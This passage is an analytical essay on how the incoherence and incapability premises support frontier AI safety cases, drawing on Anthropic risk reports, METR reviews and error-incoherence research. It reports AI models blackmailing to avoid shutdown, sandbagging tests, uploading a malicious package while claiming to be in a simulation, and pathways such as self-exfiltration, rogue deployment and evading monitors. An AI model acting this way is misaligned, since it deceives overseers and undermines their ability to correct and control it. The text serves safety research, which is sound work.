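# How Long Arguments from Incoherence and Incapability Can Support an AI Safety Case

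## What a safety case is and what these two arguments claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Since about 2024, researchers and a few companies have been working out what a safety case would look like for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

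The safety cases attempted so far rely heavily on two premises. The incoherence premise is that a model's misaligned drives are sporadic and do not form a goal that is stable across interactions. (A drive is a tendency to pursue some outcome, whether for one task or across many.) The incapability premise is that a model could not carry out a seriously harmful plan unaided and unnoticed, even if it tried. Both premises describe the limits of a particular model at a particular time, so a safety case that relies on them can become outdated even if it was correct when written.

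### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Firms in those industries used to show that a design was safe by following set rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave firms little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases grew out of that objection. Reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe.

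*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of car brakes, which shows how the claim, evidence and argument in a safety case fit together. Suppose brake cables snap too rarely for it to happen in testing, but often enough that it will happen to some driver once the manufacturer has sold enough cars. The claim is that the driver can still stop, and the evidence is test results for cables and brakes. The evidence supports the claim only with an argument connecting the two, which is that each wheel has its own brake, so one broken cable leaves the others working. That argument holds only if the brakes do not all fail at once. If the four brakes shared a fluid line, every test result would still be true, but the claim would be false. The brakes' independence is therefore a load-bearing claim, meaning that the conclusion does not hold without it.

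Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch one for an AI model. Its objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. Its scope includes a buffer for a certain amount of extra training and a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and memory). Once the model uses up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. This is an early example of an expiry condition, which is a date, measurement or event, fixed in advance, after which the case no longer counts.

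Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also concede that a poor safety case can give false assurance. Clymer and colleagues cite the inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, whose author, Charles Haddon-Cave, wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for ways the aircraft could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both, with outside experts writing a risk case to be weighed against the developer's safety case.

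### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They illustrate each with a reason to be confident that a robber won't take a diamond. The robber might be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), might be in jail (control), or might be able to take the diamond but be firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). Or we might hire a security firm and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on a trusted AI adviser that vouches for other systems.

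An inability argument begins with a red team, whose job is to think like an attacker. The team lists the strategies the model or its users could use to cause the harm if nothing held them back. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. *Safety Cases* gives several examples, including opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, as a stand-in for earning a living and spreading across the internet. Finally, the developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks and shows that it still fails them.

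That failure is evidence of incapability only if three more assumptions hold, and any of them could be false without changing the test score. The training must be the kind that would bring out the ability if the model had it. The model must not acquire the ability later, while it is in use. And the red team must be roughly as good at finding strategies as the real adversaries, who may include the model.

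Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capability as strong evidence that a developer can gather now, but they expect the approach to scale badly. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Control arguments remain usable somewhat longer because they rely partly on monitoring and restricted access, but they still depend on the model being unable to get around the restrictions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes that because inability and control arguments both need the system to stay below some threshold of capability, both should eventually fail, and safety cases will then have to rely on trustworthiness.

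Trustworthiness is much harder to show. The developer needs reliable tests of behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances, plus a reason to think that the good behaviour will continue in use. Rare inputs may be absent from testing but appear among millions of real conversations, and the conditions of use may differ from those of the tests in ways that change the model's behaviour. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought that making a conservative argument of this kind for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research advances.

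### Where the two premises fit

The incapability premise is an inability argument qualified by the word "unnoticed". A strict inability argument claims that the model could not do the harm even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Adding "unnoticed" makes the premise easier to satisfy, because it can hold even if the model could carry out the harmful steps, as long as it would give itself away. The premise then depends partly on monitoring, as a control argument does, so a developer who relies on it should say which monitoring it assumes.

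The incoherence premise is about motives, like a trustworthiness argument, but it claims much less. Clymer and colleagues list properties that could make a model trustworthy, and the closest match is "non-agency", the absence of goal-directed tendencies. A developer could hardly claim non-agency for a model that spends hours working through a software project, but can still claim that the model's *bad* drives don't persist. The model may cheat on one task or overstep its permissions on another, but these lapses don't serve a common goal. In the diamond analogy, the robber is now an impulsive shoplifter, who does steal things but is unlikely to spend six months planning a museum raid.

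Clymer and colleagues distinguish uncorrelated infractions, where separate copies of a model misbehave at unrelated moments, from correlated ones, where they misbehave together. A developer who relies on the incoherence premise is roughly betting that a model's infractions are uncorrelated. Other systems that are working properly can catch uncorrelated infractions. A developer who widens access in stages also has a chance to see the rate of these infractions rise before they become frequent enough to coincide, whereas correlated infractions may come without that warning.

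The premise therefore protects mainly against sustained harm, which needs many reliable steps or many runs pushing in the same direction. It protects much less against one-off harm, where a single misaligned act in a single run is enough. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, accepted this in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report qualified its claim about goals by saying that Claude Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. It found strong reassurance against harms that need long, careful and hidden execution, but less against one-off actions, and did not consider the general arguments sufficient by themselves. So it also examined nine pathways individually, each a specific route by which a model's misaligned actions could contribute to a catastrophe.

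### The basic terms

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines *misalignment* in terms of computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's constitution for the model. Honest mistakes don't count. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give an example from their earlier experiments, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

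*Pervasive misalignment* appears across a broad range of inputs, so testing should reveal it. A model that faked its results whenever a task became difficult, whether in coding, mathematics or office work, would be pervasively misaligned. *Context-dependent misalignment* appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a case where it was triggered by a mention of the sea, which an evaluator would have no reason to try.

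These two terms are easy to confuse with coherence. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put "coherent" and "context-dependent" misalignment at opposite ends of one spectrum, and suggested measuring coherence by the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation. By August it was treating how widely misalignment appears and whether it serves a goal as separate questions. The later scheme is better for a safety case, because a model could act badly very rarely but always toward the same goal. Mowshowitz, who objects to dividing misalignment into pervasive and context-dependent, points out that the narrow context might be the model's own confidence that nobody is training or testing it, or a moment when it has a lot to gain. Such misalignment would rarely appear in the record but would still be dangerous.

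*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned openly about whether it was in a test, and that this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to go along with misuse. A model's statements about whether it is in a test are not always reliable. Anthropic later described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. There was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with its knowing that.

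*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic found one transcript in which Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers to a research test and submitted a worse one to attract less attention.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example by training it on worked demonstrations of a task, as in the inability argument above. It matters because a low score supports the incapability premise only if it reflects what the model can't do. The score could also be low because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model held back. Anthropic admitted in the pilot report that it was not highly confident in its elicitation on any of its three tests of sabotage ability.

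### Who has relied on these premises

Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) on 28 October 2025. Its summary includes both premises: the company was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, not arguing that it fell below a level set beforehand. Despite this difference, the reasoning has the same form as a safety case and can fail in the same ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day. METR agreed that the risk was very low but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding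 and about stable goals.

In February 2026 Anthropic used both premises again for Claude Opus 4.6, in the model's *Sabotage Risk Report* and in that month's company-wide report. In April it applied them to Mythos Preview and judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

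For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed their means, motive and opportunity. Means corresponds to the incapability premise and motive to the incoherence premise. Opportunity, which is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards, belongs to control. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. Two years later, METR thought it plausible that internal agents had enough means, motive and opportunity to start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves, though not a highly robust one.

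Anyone who writes or judges a case on these premises has five tasks, best done in order. The first is to state each premise precisely enough that some observation would count against it. The second is to test each premise separately, since scattered lapses are little evidence of what a model could do if it tried. The third is to check whether the two premises can fail together. In the February report, for instance, Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals rested partly on the model being unable to hide them. The fourth is for the developer to set expiry conditions that take effect before the model's abilities exceed what the evidence covers. The last is to re-evaluate the case when it expires and whenever a trigger occurs, which is an observation that obliges the developer to re-examine the case early.

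## Stating the two premises so that they can be tested

Nobody can test a premise until its author says what observation would contradict it. Anthropic has published both premises in several wordings since October 2025, and some are much easier to check than others. The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 has the simplest wording, and the report of August 2026 has the most elaborate.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

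In the pilot report, Anthropic split the incapability premise into two claims and added another for the incoherence premise:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
2. On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. Opus 4 probably has no dangerous goals or values that are "stable across interactions", though it may still act badly in rare, isolated contexts.

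The evidence of unreliability included many ordinary mistakes. Opus 4 sometimes got two- and three-digit sums wrong, tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up, and imported functions that do not exist from common Python libraries. A model this clumsy can still succeed occasionally, but the developer is protected because its failures are visible. If a model botches nine acts of sabotage for each one it completes, people have nine extra chances to notice. Anthropic expected that a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead it to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it far more closely. The unreliability claim therefore depends on the claim about hiding, because unseen failures give no warning.

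Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 might be faking its unreliability, and thought this very unlikely. The company had trained hard for reliability, which would make sandbagging difficult. Faking would also serve few purposes, because a model that seems unreliable gets less access and less use. And earlier models had improved gradually, so faking would require a sudden jump from real unreliability to skilled deception.

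The words "even when told to" make the claim about hiding a claim about ability, which a tester can check by instructing the model to conceal something and counting how often a monitor catches it. Without those words, the developer could defend the claim by pointing to a clean record, which might only mean that the model had never tried to hide anything.

The claim about goals is harder to check. Anthropic argued that when Opus 4 acted against its usual aims, it mostly took its new aims from the unusual situation and was not revealing a broader goal. Anthropic therefore predicted that Opus 4 would not commit sabotage that required either dangerous acts in most ordinary contexts or subtle acts coordinated across many unconnected contexts. An auditor who found the model favouring the same unwanted outcome in unrelated tasks would have evidence against the claim. But the caveat about rare, isolated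 contexts can be used to explain away almost any single incident, because Anthropic did not specify how many acts would be too many to count as isolated.

### Which premise covers which pathway

For each of the nine pathways in the pilot report, Anthropic rated how often the model would need to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest act would be (complexity). The argument can rely more on the model's limited capabilities when the acts are harder. The more often the model has to act in independent contexts, the more it would need a consistent goal, and the audit had found none. Where a pathway needs neither difficult nor frequent acts, the developer has to rely on monitoring and other specific defences.

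Combining these ratings with the distinction between one-off and sustained harm gives the following picture.

| Pathway | Frequency / complexity (Anthropic's ratings) | Kind of harm | Premise that mainly covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High / low | Sustained | Incoherence |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low / high | One-off, difficult | Incapability |
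| Code backdoors that help future models | Low / high | One-off, difficult | Incapability |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate / moderate | Sustained | Incoherence, partly incapability |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Low / low | One-off, easy | Neither |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low / high | One-off theft, then sustained | Incapability |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate / high | Sustained | Both |
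| Sabotage inside other AI developers | Varied | Either | Depends on the act |
| Sabotage of government decisions | High / moderate | Sustained | Incoherence |

(Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to an outside server. A rogue internal deployment is a copy running on the developer's systems without the usual safeguards.)

Neither premise does much to rule out leaks. Opus 4 already had access to internal documents, so posting them online would take little skill and no persistence. Anthropic called this the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophe. In a small test of 11 scenarios with ten runs each, Opus 4 came across documents that appeared to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer, and it leaked nothing. Even if all 110 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate in such scenarios would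 be about 2.7%. That bound is loose, because a handful of acts would be enough to cause the harm. Leaks are no longer among the eight pathways in the August 2026 list, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

Each act of diffuse sandbagging is easy, such as writing slightly worse code or spending too long on an unpromising idea. To do real damage, a model would have to do this very often without performing noticeably worse on safety research than on other work. Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak defence because a model may not need to reason in writing about an obvious opportunity. Most of the reassurance came from the incoherence premise. Some came from people still taking part in all the critical research, a protection Anthropic expected to weaken as it automated more of the work. Anthropic estimated that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a specific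 experiment or safeguard. If the incoherence premise failed for diffuse sandbagging, the remaining defences would be weak.

The phrase "stable across interactions" also overlooks goals that persist without the model itself holding them. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on an outside server with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It found that the model was very likely to pursue whatever goals the prompt set, and seemed unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened. Anthropic also noted that one misaligned run could affect many later ones by changing the instructions of a widely used internal tool. The incoherence premise should therefore cover goals stored in prompts, files and tools.

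### The arithmetic of rare attempts

An invented example illustrates why the incoherence premise gives so little protection against one-off harm. Suppose a model performs ten million runs a month, and in one run per million it has a drive toward some harmful act. The runs are unconnected, so the incoherence premise is true. The expected number of completed acts is

completed acts per month = runs × frequency of the drive × chance of success

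The first two factors give 10 attempts a month. If 1% of attempts succeed, the model completes 0.1 acts a month, or about one every ten months. If a more capable successor has the same drive at the same frequency but succeeds half the time, it completes 5 acts a month. That is fifty times the harm, with no change in how often the drive appears or whether it forms a goal.

At best, the incoherence premise helps to limit how often the drive occurs, and the incapability premise limits the chance of success. Neither limits the number of runs, so tripling usage triples the expected harm even if the model doesn't change. An ordinary audit would also be unlikely to reveal the drive, because testers who sampled 10,000 typical runs would have about a 1% chance of seeing an attempt.

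The risk of sustained harm also depends on whether misaligned acts in different runs share a cause. Suppose a harmful outcome requires three particular runs to push toward it, and each does so with probability 0.001. If the runs are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.001³, or one in a billion. But suppose a single cause affects all three, such as a goal that the model always pursues when a certain project comes up. If that cause is present one time in a thousand and always has its effect, the joint chance is about 0.001. The risk is a million times higher, although each run misbehaves just as often. Reporting only the rate of misaligned acts therefore doesn't test the incoherence premise, because the same rate is consistent with both cases.

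The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that the harm needs three particular runs. Among ten million runs a month, about 10,000 would push in the harmful direction even if the runs were independent. If any three of those were enough, the harm would be almost certain. Independence protects the developer only where the harm requires specific runs to push in the harmful direction together, such as those that write, review and approve the same piece of code. The premise therefore needs to specify which runs those are.

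### What Anthropic learned from writing the pilot report

Bowman (2025), the pilot report's lead author, said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable enough for catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would notice and intervene if the model attempted sabotage. Bowman concluded that this plan "doesn't quite work, at least with current models".

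The argument from capability was already dubious for simple sabotage, because models without monitoring could do "a lot of quite scary things". The argument from intentions almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that something in the context might occasionally push a model out of its normal persona. The resulting misaligned persona might last for only one transcript and still have a chance to do damage. This is the one-in-a-million drive in the arithmetic above, and it limits how much assurance any argument from intentions can give. Neither Anthropic nor any other frontier lab had all the infrastructure needed to make the argument from noticing and intervening compelling, and there were difficult trade-offs with privacy and response time.

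The team therefore listed the nine pathways and defended a few dozen small claims, then used a couple of pages per pathway to explain how the evidence fitted together. Small claims are easier to test. For example, a colleague can stage a particular act to check that a particular monitor flags it and that a named person then responds within an hour. "The model is safe because we would notice" is too vague to check this way. The team spent most of its effort finding out who would see a given behaviour, whom that person would tell, and whether anyone would get an urgent alert. This meant talking to hundreds of people, and the whole exercise took about six months.

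It also showed that the argument depended on claims nobody had recognized as important. Bowman mentions a file-permissions issue that no one had been tracking but that mattered for two or three pathways. The team had spent more than two years on misalignment safety cases, including detailed exercises for hypothetical future models, but found that working with a real deployment changed its focus dramatically. The advice to other developers was to start early.

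### The eight claims of August 2026

General clumsiness became less prominent in Anthropic's later arguments. In the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason for a narrower claim, that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. The August report, which covered Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2, made eight headline claims, none of them about general reliability. The first was that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to evaluate and correct them. This claim keeps the "unnoticed" part of the incapability premise and drops most of the rest. It is the most important of the eight, since Anthropic acknowledges that many of the others would fail if it did.

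The incoherence premise no longer has a claim of its own. Anthropic instead divides risk by whether the misalignment is known, meaning that the company has reason to think it exists, and divides unknown misalignment into pervasive and context-dependent. It counts misalignment as severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. For each type, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

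The total is the sum over the three types. Five of the eight claims supply ratings for the factors:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Unmitigated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High; Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

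The remaining two claims concern scope. One is that the list of pathways is sufficient, and the other is that deliberately engineered misalignment adds little risk.

This is a clear improvement on the pilot report, because a critic can dispute a single cell of the table. But Mowshowitz calls the formula an "accounting identity". It is true by definition, so no observation could contradict it, and it helps only to the extent that somebody can measure the factors. Anthropic rates them in words. If one reader takes "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another takes it to mean one in fifty, their estimates of the risk from pervasive misalignment differ by a factor of twenty, yet both can say they agree with the report.

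The factors also depend on one another. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. If misalignment occurs in a broad range of situations and is still unknown, the developer's detection methods have already failed, so it is optimistic to expect mitigations that rely on detection to work. The developer should estimate the unmitigated share by assuming that the misalignment has escaped notice so far, which will usually give a higher estimate.

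For reversible harms other than sandbagging inside the company, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause such harm would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where a monitor could see them, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that the company would then act. This argument depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, ten independent attempts all get past it only about 3% of the time, but a single attempt gets past it 70% of the time. Anthropic used similar reasoning in the pilot report for targeted sabotage and code backdoors, where it expected that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough. But it had rated both as low-frequency pathways, so there might be few attempts to catch.

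Mowshowitz also objects to the four steps because the dangerous kind of misalignment might look much like the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates, in which case catching it once would not prompt a strong response. Anthropic addresses irreversible harms inside the company separately. It focuses on self-exfiltration and rogue deployment, and argues that it would probably catch and contain either one. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from exfiltrating itself.

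Anthropic is less confident about unknown context-dependent misalignment than about the pervasive kind, and Mowshowitz finds the supporting arguments weak, mostly appeals to the company's experience. This matters because a rare drive toward a one-off harm would normally be context-dependent. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that some context-dependent misalignment could be more damaging and harder to detect than it expects.

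Mowshowitz also disputes that the list of pathways is sufficient. Anthropic wrote the list and then explained how it had dealt with each item. In Mowshowitz's view, that would be good evidence about other dangers only if Anthropic had not considered the eight pathways while building its defences, as with a held-out test set. The threat model also concentrates on intentional harm and leaves out damage that a model does incidentally while pursuing something else. Such an incident might be serious and still not count against any of the eight claims.

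How much outsiders can test depends on what they can see. For the pilot report, METR received an extended unredacted version and could request information from many parts of the company. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the internal report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence the developer presents, but they cannot check whether the developer left something out.

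### Faults of wording

The most common fault is the lack of a rate. "Unreliable", "rare" and "reliably hide" could each describe anything from one run in three to one in a million. Bowman says that Anthropic avoided the term "safety case" partly because in other fields it implies rigorous methods grounded in decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety does not have. That lack justifies wide error bars, but a developer can still commit to a number. "Tens of minutes" in the pilot report is better than most such phrases, but it doesn't specify what share of longer tasks the model would have to complete for the claim to be false. It also doesn't specify whether the minutes are the model's working time or the time a skilled person would need, which can be very different. A time horizon specifies both, since it is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's time, that a model completes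 at a stated success rate.

A premise may also fail to specify the setting. Anthropic found simulated scenarios in which Opus 4 took extreme actions tens of percent of the time, though such actions were rare overall and difficult to elicit. A premise that says only "rare" could therefore be true or false depending on which finding the reader has in mind. Ability also depends on the setting. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4 did better overall than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, when both worked without extended written reasoning. With extended reasoning, it was far easier to catch. Any claim that a model could not act unnoticed should therefore name the monitor, what it reads and how much of the traffic it covers. The August report is much more specific about this. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's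 monitors covers a 25% sample of exchanges from the most common coding software where the model might take an action with real impact.

A developer who leaves the word "coherent" undefined can switch between two meanings when a result is awkward. Anthropic's April 2026 measure was the share of inputs that trigger misaligned computation. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the August report, a model is coherently misaligned if it is aimed at some goal or set of preferences that the developer disfavours. A model that cheats on a third of its difficult tasks, each time just to finish that task, scores high on the April measure but is incoherent by the August definition.

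With these faults corrected, an incoherence premise might read (the rate is invented): "In internal coding work, with the current prompts, tools and stored files, the model takes an action that could contribute to a listed pathway in fewer than one in 100,000 runs. Such actions, when they come from unrelated tasks, favour the same outcome no more often than chance would predict." A higher rate of such actions, or a tendency for those from unrelated tasks to favour the same outcome, would contradict the premise.

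The matching incapability premise might read, "When we train and instruct the model to try, it completes fewer than 5% of a fixed set of sabotage tasks without our current monitor flagging it. Each task would take a skilled person up to eight hours." A score of 8% would contradict this premise. If the monitor changed, the premise would be unsupported until someone repeated the test.

The developer should set the 5% figure according to how much harm it is prepared to accept. With ten attempts a month, as in the earlier example, a 5% success rate allows one completed act every two months. That may be tolerable for a bug that engineers can find and fix, but not for the theft of a model's weights. To expect fewer than one completed act in ten years, the developer would need a success rate below one in 1,200, and a test with a few hundred trials cannot establish a rate that low. For harms that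 severe, the developer also has to reduce the number of attempts that could succeed, for instance by giving far fewer runs the permissions the act requires.

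## Measuring whether a model's failures are random or consistent

If the incoherence premise is true, a model's misaligned acts should have no common aim. The best-known attempt to measure this is based on how a model fails over many attempts at the same task. The results give the premise some support. But a model with a consistent goal can also get a reassuring score, so a developer who cites the measure needs to know exactly what it counts.

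### The hot mess essay

In a March 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He pointed out that humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. The essay questioned the assumption, made in many arguments for concern about AI, that a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal with great consistency.

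To test the theory, he enlisted acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four people listed 60 entries in all, covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he described as how well a single, consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis. Among living creatures, among machine learning models and among organisations, the entries ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

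The survey measured opinions, and the raters agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, found the essay's arguments reasonable but too weak to significantly support its conclusions. Other readers suspected that the raters had taken "coherent" to mean "easy to describe". Under that definition, a thermostat with one simple job seems more coherent than Google with its thousands of projects, although Google can accomplish far more.

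A more important objection for a safety case is that a system that is good at reaching outcomes is dangerous whether or not its goals are consistent. Humans are inconsistent, yet they build roads and helicopters and have far more influence on their surroundings than any other animal. Sohl-Dickstein had partly allowed for this by suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If a new model has ten times the capability of its predecessor, but the fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the new model is still five times as effective. A developer who shows that a model is incoherent therefore still has to measure what it can do.

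### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the co-authors. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options 30 times, and the right answer is A. If it picks C every time, all of its error is bias, but if its answers are spread across all four options, much of its error is variance.

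Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

Both totals cover all the questions in a test. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. Because the score is a share, it doesn't show how often the model fails. A new model can make far fewer errors than its predecessor and still have higher error-incoherence.

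Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and sampled at least 30 answers to each question. In their multiple-choice knowledge tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, sampling three answers with each of ten sets of examples.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. These were frontier reasoning models when the research took place in summer 2025, but developers have since released much more capable ones. The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (real software problems to fix, graded by unit tests) and a set of questions about AI risk. Some of the AI risk questions covered self-preservation or whether the model would accept changes to its training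 objectives.

### The effects of longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Hägele and colleagues found this by sorting the questions by a model's average reasoning length and dividing them into equal groups. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. The evidence is thinner for the multiple-choice questions about AI risk, because the published plots leave out the question sets that had no noticeable trend. In one extreme example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected.

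Questions that need longer reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length for that question. They did the same with the number of actions on SWE-bench. The longer halves had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. But allowing a model more reasoning through its settings slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4.

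Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy MMLU questions their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

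Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This is encouraging, but the models were tiny and every training example demonstrated the right objective. A commercial model's training may reward something its developer didn't intend.

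A developer can't use these results to predict whether its next model will fail more or less consistently than the current one, so it has to measure each new model.

### A worked example with one input

In a safety test, the outcome is often simpler than a multiple-choice answer, because the model either takes the harmful act or doesn't. Suppose testers run a model many times on one fixed input. They record 1 when the act occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so the target is 0. If the act occurs in a share *q* of runs, the average outcome is *q*, and the calculation is:

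bias² = (q − 0)² = q²

variance = q(1 − q)

error = q² + q(1 − q) = q

error-incoherence = q(1 − q) ÷ q = 1 − q

Hägele and colleagues use the same arithmetic for SWE-bench, where each unit test passes or fails.

On a single input, then, error-incoherence is just one minus the frequency of the act. An act that occurs in 1% of runs scores 0.99 whether it is a random slip or comes from a steady goal that the model rarely acts on.

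A model that always misbehaves on one rare input scores 0 on that input, which correctly identifies the behaviour as consistent. But testers get this score only if they test that input. If they don't, and the model behaves well on everything else, they record no error and the score is undefined.

Averaging over many inputs can hide such a case even when the testers have found it. Suppose the act occurs in 1% of runs on each of 1,000 inputs and in every run on one further input. The total error is 10 + 1 = 11, and the total squared bias is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so overall error-incoherence is 1 − 1.1/11, or 0.9. With that score, the model's failures look mostly random, although one input triggers the act every time. A developer should therefore publish the frequency for each input as well as the overall score.

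The score also depends on what the testers count as the same input. Suppose they ask one question with ten different sets of worked examples, and one set always triggers the act while the other nine never do. If the testers pool the runs, the act occurs in 10% of them and error-incoherence is 0.9. If they analyse each set separately, the one that triggers the act scores 0. Pooling would lead them to mistake context-dependent misalignment for randomness. When they repeat a run, they should hold the whole context fixed, including the system prompt, stored files and tools.

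### Evidence from newer models

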